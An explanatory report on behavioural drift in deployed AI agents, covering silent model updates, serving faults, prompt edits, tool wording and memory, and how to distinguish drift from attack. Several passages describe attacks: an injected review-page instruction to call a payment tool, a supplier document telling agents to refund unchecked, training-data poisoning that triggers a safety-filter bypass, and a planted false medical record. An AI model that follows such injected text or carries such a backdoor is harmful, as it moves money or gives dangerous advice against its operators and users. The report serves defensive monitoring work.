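# Behavioural drift in deployed AI agents, and how to tell it from an attack

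## What a deployed agent is made of, and what counts as drift or attack

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an AI agent responds to comparable inputs, whatever its cause. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and acts on the results over several steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and handle payments. Besides the model, an agent includes instructions, filters, documents and tools, which several groups of people maintain, some of them at other companies. Any of these groups can change the agent's behaviour even when the operator (the business that runs the agent) hasn't changed its own code. An attacker who tampers with the same parts can produce the same symptoms. An operator who can't distinguish an attack from a routine change may shut down a working service to look for a nonexistent intruder, or fail to stop a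 real one.

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that handles about 2,000 conversations a day. The agent reads the shop's refund policy from a searchable document store, looks up orders with one tool and issues refunds with another. On an ordinary day, 4% of conversations (about 80) end in a refund. Overnight, the figure rises to 9% (about 180), although nobody at the shop deployed any code.

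### One request, from message to refund

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment the agent runs in. The agent's behaviour depends on all four. The harness is the software around the model that assembles the prompt, keeps the conversation history, runs the tools and sets the model's options. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trace a request through eight stages between the user's message and the reply.

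At the shop, a request begins when a customer writes that her parcel never came and she wants a refund. Only she controls this text. Most customers are honest, but a dishonest one can use the message to try to persuade the agent to ignore its instructions.

The harness then puts the system prompt in front of her message. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, here on tone and when to refund. The shop's team writes them, and in many companies people can edit them without a software release. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on how financial institutions keep track of their models, points out that if someone edits the prompt outside change control, an agent's purpose can change with no recorded model change. The prompt also contains the tool definitions, which give the model each tool's name, description, and input and output format. OpenAI's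 *Function calling* documentation explains that these definitions go into the system message. The model therefore processes the refund tool's description in much the same way as the operator's instructions, and rewording that description can change when the model calls the tool.

Next the harness searches the retrieval index, a store of documents, and copies the best matches for "lost parcel" into the prompt. The shop's engineers decide what goes into the index and when to refresh it, but whoever wrote a document controls the words that the model will read. A colleague wrote the refund policy, but if the index also includes suppliers' pages or product reviews, some of the text comes from strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. In one of the constructed examples in Zhang and colleagues, a review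 page contains a hidden claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator, along with an instruction to call the payment tool.

The harness sends the whole prompt to the model provider. The provider can retrain or compress the model, or change what surrounds it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, the numbers that training produces. The system layer covers changes to prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access and the routing of requests. The surface layer covers such things as differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface. A change at any layer is a silent update if the provider makes it without disclosing a named version and a date.

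Moderation checks are classifiers and rules that block, alter or reroute what goes into the model and what comes out. The provider runs some, the operator may add others, and a cloud company that resells the model may add its own. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same model behaves differently depending on where the shop buys it.

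The model needs the operator's application to look up an order. It returns a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and the application runs the tool and sends the result back in a second call. The model then writes an answer or requests another tool. OpenAI lists refunds for lost orders among its sample uses. The application's code can enforce a refund ceiling regardless of what the model requests, but a ceiling stated only in the prompt depends on the model following it.

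The shop's engineers can change their own tools but may have less control over tools from outside. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which the tool maker's server supplies the names, descriptions and formats. According to the *Tools* page of the protocol's specification (2025), a server that offers change notices should send one when its list of tools changes. The protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) also lets agents keep a stored copy of the list for as long as the server permits. Either way, a tool maker can reword a description when no one at the shop is watching.

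The tool's result is also text, and other parties may have written it. For example, the shop's order system reports a delivery status that comes from the courier. If the courier starts to label late parcels "exception", the model may read the word as "lost" and issue a refund. To do so, the model calls the refund tool and the application moves the money. The reply then goes through the output checks to the customer.

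Because nobody deployed code, we can rule out the application itself as the cause of the jump to 9%. The cause could still be the prompt, the index, the model, the filters, the outside tools or the courier's data.

### Two questions that sort the causes

To sort a change, an operator has to ask whether its effect stayed within limits set beforehand, and whether an adversary caused it.

Operators have to set the limits themselves, because no provider knows what a particular deployment can tolerate. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call these limits production contracts, which are explicit rules with measurable thresholds. The operator tests every update against them before adopting it. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations. They concede that they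 chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and that nobody yet has a principled way to set thresholds strict enough to catch real regressions without raising too many false alarms.

A limit of "no change at all" would be useless. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, includes a simple measure of change between two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

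Here x is a request drawn from a test set, and g₁ and g₂ give the type of outcome (answer, refuse, escalate, authorise an action) that the old and new versions choose for it. If the shop replays 1,000 old requests and 50 get a different type of outcome, D is 0.05. The new version may have corrected 50 mistakes, so someone should inspect those requests before calling the change a failure. D also doesn't measure changes within an outcome type. If the new version refunds the same customers but pays each of them double, D is zero.

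Suppose the shop allows an authorised change to move the refund rate by at most one percentage point. Benign tuning is an authorised change whose effect stays within such limits, as when the support team rewrites the prompt in a friendlier tone and the rate settles at 4.3%. A drift event is a measured change in behaviour that exceeds the limits and that no adversary caused, as when a new version of the model treats "we may refund" as "we refund" and raises the rate to 9%.

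An attack is a change in behaviour, of any size, that an adversary inside or outside the organisation caused on purpose. If a ring of fraudsters finds a wording that gets the agent to grant six undeserved refunds a day, the rate rises from 4% to 4.3%, the same as it did with the friendlier prompt. The second question therefore overrides the first, and a rate within the limits does not prove that the agent is safe.

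Other writers define drift differently. For Chishti and colleagues, behavioural drift means unintended changes that can violate an application's requirements, which is close to a drift event. Zhang and colleagues use "model drift" for both accidental and hostile causes. Their examples include a faulty data pipeline that fills a legal agent's index with outdated case law, and an adversary who gives high ratings to answers that leak internal information, so that retraining makes such answers more common. A single category makes sense for monitoring, because the same instruments can detect both. It is less useful after detection, when the legal agent's operator has to restore the old index, while the other operator has to find out who sent the ratings and what else they touched.

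### Cases that fit badly

Some changes are unauthorised but well meant. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly blocked sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved change to the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes a gentler account from Babuschkin, that the employee made the change "because they thought it would help". Reviewers reportedly missed the edit, and xAI reversed it after users complained. If the gentler account is right, no adversary was involved. Such an edit is a failure of change control whatever its effect, and is also a drift event if its effect exceeds the operator's limits.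 Even if the effect were small, the edit would not count as benign tuning, because nobody had authorised it. However, this classification depends on the employee's motive, as described by an executive of the company under criticism.

A hostile insider has a different motive but can change the agent in the same way. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, and the bot then kept bringing up "white genocide". xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). This establishes that the person lacked permission for the edit, but not why they made it. If an insider meant harm, the edit is an attack, even if they used valid credentials and changed only one line.

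In the reverse case, an approved update carries malicious content. Zhang and colleagues imagine an adversary who slips examples into the data for an automated retraining job, so that the model learns to bypass a safety filter whenever certain trigger words appear. The pipeline then installs the new model without anyone reviewing what changed. The same thing could happen at the shop through the weekly refresh of the index, if a supplier's document contained a line telling agents to refund without checking the order. This would be an attack even if a manager had approved the refresh, unaware of that line, and every entry in the change log was in order. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show that a valid approval does not rule out an adversary.

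### Why nobody can read authorisation off the output

A model's answer depends on the text in its prompt, its weights, its settings and some randomness, but not on who typed the text. Whether a manager or an intruder adds the sentence "be generous with late parcels", the agent will refund the same parcels at the same rate, and no analysis of its replies will show which of them added it. Whether the change was authorised depends on who made it and what they were permitted to do, and the evidence for that is in records of who changed what.

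An agent's outputs are a poor guide to which of its components changed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function for Chishti and colleagues that passed all their tests one day, but the next day its version failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected a silent change in the infrastructure. But the web page they used shows no fixed version, and some of their identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain the failure. They write that a change in behaviour might come from new weights, a modified safety policy, the serving system or ordinary randomness. Abraham and Bucknall also cannot tell a changed model from a changed deployment when the system is behind a closed interface.

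Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent can keep producing the same distribution of answers while its reasoning shifts to a different and perhaps exploitable justification, so steady output doesn't prove that nothing has changed. A shop agent might refuse the same refund claims as before, but because the customers sound unsure rather than because the policy excludes the claims. The refund rate would stay the same until someone exploited this by sounding confident.

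### Two other things people call drift

The first is a change in what users ask. Suppose the shop ships a bad batch of kettles. The refund rate is a sum over types of request,

refund rate = Σ pₖ × qₖ

where pₖ is the share of conversations of type k and qₖ is the chance that the agent refunds a request of that type. If the agent refunds 80% of complaints about faulty goods and nothing else, and such complaints make up 5% of conversations, the rate is 4%. Let them rise to 11.25% and the rate is 9%, with an agent that treats every customer exactly as it did the day before. Behavioural drift is a change in q. A change in p alone is not drift in this sense, although Zhang and colleagues count it as model drift, whether it follows a product launch or an attacker who floods the agent with chosen phrases. This is why the definition speaks of comparable inputs, and why the raw refund rate cannot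 establish that the agent has changed at all.

The word also describes agents that change through their own accumulated history. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses it for a gradual decline over long interactions with no explicit change to the system. Across 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 50.6% in drifting systems, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These figures are projections, not measurements of deployed agents. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes a similar process to stored memory. Repeated summarising can remove detail, a clumsy workaround can become a habit, or accumulated biases can pull the agent away from its original instructions. A note at the shop that reads "refunded as an exception, customer very upset" might shrink over several summaries to "refund upset customers". To test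 whether a memory is the cause, *DriftGuard* (2026) compares the agent's actions with the memory in place and with it neutralised, and checks whether the choice of tool, its arguments or the order of the calls has changed.

Such changes meet the broad definition of behavioural drift, but they require a different search. There is no component update to find, and the change tends to build up over many conversations, whereas the shop's refund rate jumped in one night. An outsider can write to memory too, so the separation is not perfect. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which an adversary plants a false patient record in a medical agent's long-term memory, which later leads the agent to recommend a dangerous dose. The attack leaves the model, the prompt and the tools unchanged.

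## Changes to the model and to how it is served

The shop's harness specifies a model by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. A change by the provider could therefore have shifted the shop's refund rate overnight, even if the model name in the shop's code stayed the same.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model that a customer can request by its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for that model's most recent snapshot. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told customers that it typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and it recommended exact snapshots for production. A customer using the alias would get the new snapshot on a day Anthropic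 chose.

Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that gets updated. Anthropic's identifiers have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is still a fixed snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic describes the belief that such names track the latest version as a common misconception. Google's auto-updated Gemini aliases do track the latest stable model. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for.

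Their clearest case is deepseek-chat, a name that the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered continuously since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the model behind the name changed across ten releases documented in DeepSeek's release notes. Customers who read the notes could have tracked the changes, but an operator whose logs contain only the name has to work out from the dates which model answered a given request.

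### What can change under a fixed name

Further training changes weights that a model uses for every kind of answer, so training meant to improve one skill can alter behaviour elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice increased the models' self-interest and their willingness to comply with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. Only some kinds of behaviour changed, so a single score averaged over all the test questions would have missed the shift. Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, so the experiment does not estimate how often a provider's ordinary updates do the same.

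A provider can also change a model without retraining it by storing its weights with fewer bits per number. This is called quantization, and it makes the model cheaper to run. The rounding slightly shifts the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Usually this makes no difference, but if the shop's agent gives "approve" and "check" almost equal probability, a tiny shift can change which word it chooses, and everything it writes or does afterwards follows from that choice. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Together AI, states that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while another, Groq, doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. They did not measure how differently the two versions behave.

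Routing adds another source of variation. A large provider runs each model on many servers, which can differ in their chips and settings. A router picks a server for each request and may even pick a different model. OpenAI's router, for example, shifts particularly sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models that reason at length before they answer, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. Outsiders cannot use software to test this router at scale.

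Pinning means requesting a snapshot by its exact identifier. It protects the operator from a moved alias and, if the provider keeps its word, from further training. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. It doesn't promise this for the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The company acknowledges that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. If customers notice an unexpected change on a previously stable identifier, it tells them that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That advice is reasonable for a customer whose own system hasn't changed, but the shop would first have to check whether its prompt, index or tools had.

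### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

The differences are sometimes large enough for users to notice. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traces the decline to three faults in its serving infrastructure and denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

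The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

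Some users suffered much more than others because the routing was "sticky": once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose each of the shop's conversations takes ten calls to the model. If the router picked a server afresh for every call, and misrouted 16% of calls, the share of conversations with at least one misrouted call would be

1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

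and most of those would contain only one or two. With perfectly sticky routing, only about 16% of conversations would be affected, but in those all ten calls would go to the wrong server. A few customers would meet an agent that seemed broken from start to finish, while most would notice nothing. Anthropic did in fact receive contradictory reports of this kind.

The character fault came from a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the answer. A reply to an English question could contain a Thai greeting or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

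The token-dropping fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed what they believed was a proper repair and removed the workaround.

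The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly slower.

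Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial deployments but did not catch these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect it. The evaluations were also noisy. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed outright, the score on a benchmark run on a random sample of traffic would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the reports didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

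A pinned snapshot would not have protected a customer from any of the three faults, because none of them came from a new version of the model. Where the customer bought the model mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. An operator who sent the same requests through two sellers might therefore have found good evidence of a serving fault. All these figures come from the company that made the mistakes, and no outsider can check them. But the account is unflattering and technically specific enough that I see little reason to doubt its outline.

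### How far behaviour moves between versions

The best-known early measurement comes from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task the models had to decide whether a number was prime. In another they had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1). The share of correct answers moved in opposite directions for the two models:

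| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Chance can't explain changes this large. On the happy numbers questions, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Kaplan cites two figures from the same research, 2.8% and 7.0%, for how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again.

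It is less clear that GPT-4 had lost any ability. The prompts told the models to think step by step, but on the prime numbers the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version about four, barely enough for a yes or no. The June version called almost every number composite, which earns about 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to reason in steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. Most of the measured drop therefore came from the June version no longer writing out its working. Their coding test has a similar problem, because it counted an answer as correct only if the program ran directly and passed its tests. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June, and correct code with stray text around it would fail.

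For an operator, this objection matters more for choosing a fix than for judging the damage. A harness that accepts only bare code will break when the model adds formatting, however good the code is. But a new prompt or a more tolerant parser may solve the problem, which it wouldn't if the model had lost the ability to program.

Chen and colleagues could request both snapshots separately, so they were not measuring a silent update, but their figures show what a customer using an alias could experience on the day the alias moves to a new snapshot. A model also changed while researchers were designing the test for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. The paper reports that the Gemini endpoints on Vertex AI changed twice. On topics such as committing physical violence, the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion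 about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

Kirgis and colleagues studied a case closer to the shop's, because they tested the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, on two dates. OpenAI provides that name so that developers can test the model used in ChatGPT. In each test, another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. A grader model then counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushback and referrals to help. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar margin.

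The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so a difference in testing could have produced the reversal. But GPT-4o, tested at the same two dates, scored about the same both times, which makes that explanation less likely. The comparison rests on only 14 opening prompts and a simulated user, and it can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights or the system around them. The change was an improvement, but a shop whose agent became firmer with manipulative customers would still have an agent that no longer behaved as it had in testing.

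In the same study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the programming interface that developers use, as it did in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI presents that API model as a stand-in for the one in ChatGPT. This is a reason not to test a model through one interface and rely on the results for another.

### What an outsider can check

A customer who suspects a change would like to know whether the model now in use is the one whose safety results the provider published. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to check this at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts that serve models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

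Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and whether a safety evaluation names the version tested, plus four more for hosts. One person scored the providers using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and linked every score to its evidence, which a co-author then audited. Where no provider met a criterion, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the zero. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

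Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider match a served model to its evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest because it names a fixed snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust the provider that the model named in a response is the one that produced it.

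Providers can let users check whether a deployment has changed. Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who records the hash during a test can later confirm that the same files are in use.

The scorecard measures what providers disclose, not what they do, so a low score is no evidence that a provider secretly changed anything. The shop can't tell from public documents alone whether the model is at fault.

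A provider's terms may restrict independent testing of its model. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products, which might or might not cover a test. A shop that replays its own refund requests is unlikely to count as a competitor, so the count probably overstates the obstacle for most operators. Independent auditors have more cause for concern. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competing-product clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

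The two researchers propose that regulators replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. The provider would have to update its documentation.
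- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing policy or the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The provider would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

They pair these with legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they concede that providers could tune their models to the chosen prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts.

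The component trigger would help the shop most, because it works without agreement on how much drift is too much. It might have required Anthropic to publicly list its load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, and customers could then have compared that date with when their own problems began. However, it is debatable whether load balancing counts as routing policy. No disclosure rule could have made Anthropic announce the misrouting of 5 August on the day it began, because the company didn't know about it.

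### Moving to a new snapshot on purpose

Pinning only delays change, because providers retire old models. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. The operator eventually has to choose a new snapshot, and even a fully announced upgrade can disrupt an agent.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 and much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. But Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break code written for Opus 5.

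The change that matters most for the shop is that a harness can no longer force the model to call a tool. With Opus 5, a harness could require the model to look up the order before discussing a refund, for example. Opus 5.5 rejects such a request with an error. Anthropic suggests letting the model decide and explaining in the prompt when the tool applies. A separate setting can still guarantee that a call has the right format, but not that the model makes one. The model can then skip the lookup, just as it can exceed a refund ceiling stated only in the prompt. An engineer who makes the switch just to clear the error may not notice the difference until the agent skips a lookup.

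Two of the other changes also produce errors. Developers can no longer switch off "thinking", the reasoning that the model generates before it answers, and the model rejects some older versions of the tools for operating a computer. An error at least stops the agent and helps engineers find the cause.

The remaining change can go unnoticed. As a conversation continues, the harness normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it in "thinking blocks". Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. If a conversation switches from one of those models to Opus 5.5, the API discards the blocks and the request still succeeds, so Opus 5.5 continues without the earlier reasoning. The API reports the loss only to developers who have asked to be told.

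Anthropic also checks whether anyone has altered the earlier part of a conversation, such as the system prompt or the tools, since the model produced a thinking block. An alteration causes an error by default only on accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two companies can therefore run identical code against the same model name and get different results, and neither would find the reason in its own change log. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because that is where it sees most abuse related to distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

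Several other differences raise no error. The short notes the model writes between tool calls now arrive in thinking blocks whose text is empty by default, so an agent that used to show customers its progress no longer does so. Thinking also counts towards the maximum length of a reply, so a limit chosen for Opus 5 with thinking off can cut answers short. The default reasoning effort has also changed.

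Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that existing Opus 5 prompts should perform well unchanged, but it also lists symptoms that developers may see. An unattended agent may stop partway through a long task after reporting progress, or the model may follow instructions in text that a user pasted. The guide gives no figures for how common these symptoms are. The second would look like prompt injection to a security team, and it might be prompt injection if a stranger wrote the text, even though the team's own model upgrade revealed it.

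Other upgrades pose similar problems. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists five breaking changes for code that ran on Sonnet 5. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends replacing the model name first, editing only the prompts directly tied to it, and leaving alone any older names that someone may have pinned on purpose, such as those in tests and evaluation baselines. If the upgrade would require rewiring tools, it recommends marking the upgrade as blocked instead of widening the job. Limiting the changes also makes later diagnosis easier. If the shop changes the model, the prompt and the refund tool on the same evening and refunds double by morning, any of those three changes could be the cause, as could an attack.

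## Edits to system prompts and harness settings

The shop's own staff can change the agent too, without deploying code. If someone in support adds a sentence to the system prompt, or an engineer changes how long the model may reason, the change takes effect in the next conversation. Such edits are short and often in plain English, so people tend to treat them as harmless.

### Why a short edit reaches so far

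The harness sends the system prompt with every call to the model. In a conversation with ten calls, a new line in the prompt affects ten decisions, and each decision changes the text that the model reads next. Suppose the shop's team adds "keep replies short" because it wants shorter emails to customers. The model may also write less before it chooses a tool, or skip the order lookup and base every later step on a guess.

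*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on a tool-calling benchmark, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Scores on single requests barely changed, but scores on tasks with several turns varied by up to about 3%, because an early difference led to different tool calls later. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn work to the system prompt improved one model by at least as much as further training typically does.

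Instructions also interact with each other and with what users ask. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said that a prohibition in the system prompt can badly confuse Claude if a user's instruction later contradicts it. His colleague Cat Wu described a line that told Claude always to verify changes to a web page. The line was right about 90% of the time, but it made little sense when a user wanted a quick fix, such as swapping one phrase for another. The team softened it, but Wu thought the new wording was too vague about what counts as a large change.

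The same line in a prompt can also help one model and hinder another. Shihipar said that earlier models did better with many examples in the prompt, while newer ones did better without them. The team therefore cut the Claude Code prompt by 80% for its newest models and kept the full version for older ones. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, in which the company reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. Upgrading the model may therefore change a prompt's effect even if the operator doesn't edit the prompt.

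### How wording changes the use of tools

The most important effect of rewording an agent's instructions is often on whether the agent calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested open models on the same questions under five wordings of the instructions. In the tests on molecules and on graphs (networks of connected points), the models could call a program that returned the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, called the program in nearly every graph test under one wording and in fewer than a third under another.

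Most of that gap came from the clause about how to format the answer. Wording that asked for only the answer discouraged calls the most. Without any such clause, the difference between Llama's highest and lowest call rates on graphs fell from 69 percentage points to 9.

The effect on accuracy follows from simple bookkeeping:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of tasks in which the model calls the tool, a₁ is its accuracy when it calls and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose the shop's agent makes the right refund decision in 97% of conversations where it looks up the order and in 60% of the others. If an edit to the prompt lowers the lookup rate from 95% to 30%, accuracy falls from about 95% to 71%, even though the agent handles each kind of conversation as well as before. More lookups might not restore the lost accuracy, because the agent may skip them mainly in cases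 that are hard for other reasons.

No single wording was bad for every model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the wordings by how often each model called a tool, and the rankings barely agreed across their six main models. The effect of wording also depended on the harness. Call rates on the molecule questions varied widely when the tools were described in plain text, but three models called a tool every time once the researchers declared the tools in each model's native format. Since many production agents already use native formats, the largest effects may not carry over to them. Even with the native format, though, one model's call rate in mathematics ranged from 24% to 84% across wordings.

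Changing one word in a prompt can change what an agent does. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that replacing "write" with "discuss" in a request about a function could switch a model from calling a tool to answering in text. The two verbs have different meanings, so some change is appropriate, but a colleague polishing a prompt may replace one with the other without meaning to change the agent's behaviour.

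Wording also affects how much work an agent does. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared 18 versions of the instructions on 24 programming tasks. Telling the agent to develop several approaches and implement the best one made it reason 2.4 to 7.4 times as much, depending on the model, with no credible gain in success. Demands for certainty made agents repeat tests that had already passed. A longer prompt that merely restated the task led to about as much work as the original, so the extra work came from what the instructions asked for, not from their length.

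Asking the agent to do less work also carried a risk. On one ambiguous task, an agent encouraged to stop early failed in three of five runs because it never opened the file containing the requirements. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in none of five. Five runs are too few to rule out chance, but the shop's agent might similarly fail to open the refund policy if told to be efficient.

The harness can change how much a setting matters. Weinberger and Hozez applied the same automatic control of reasoning effort to the same model and tasks in two harnesses. The control cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, where heavy reasoning was the default.

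An average can hide these changes when they cancel out. If a friendlier prompt makes the shop's agent refund 20 customers it would have refused, and refuse 20 it would have refunded, the refund rate stays at 4%. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts rewordings that turn a right answer into a wrong one separately from those that turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

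In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
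| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
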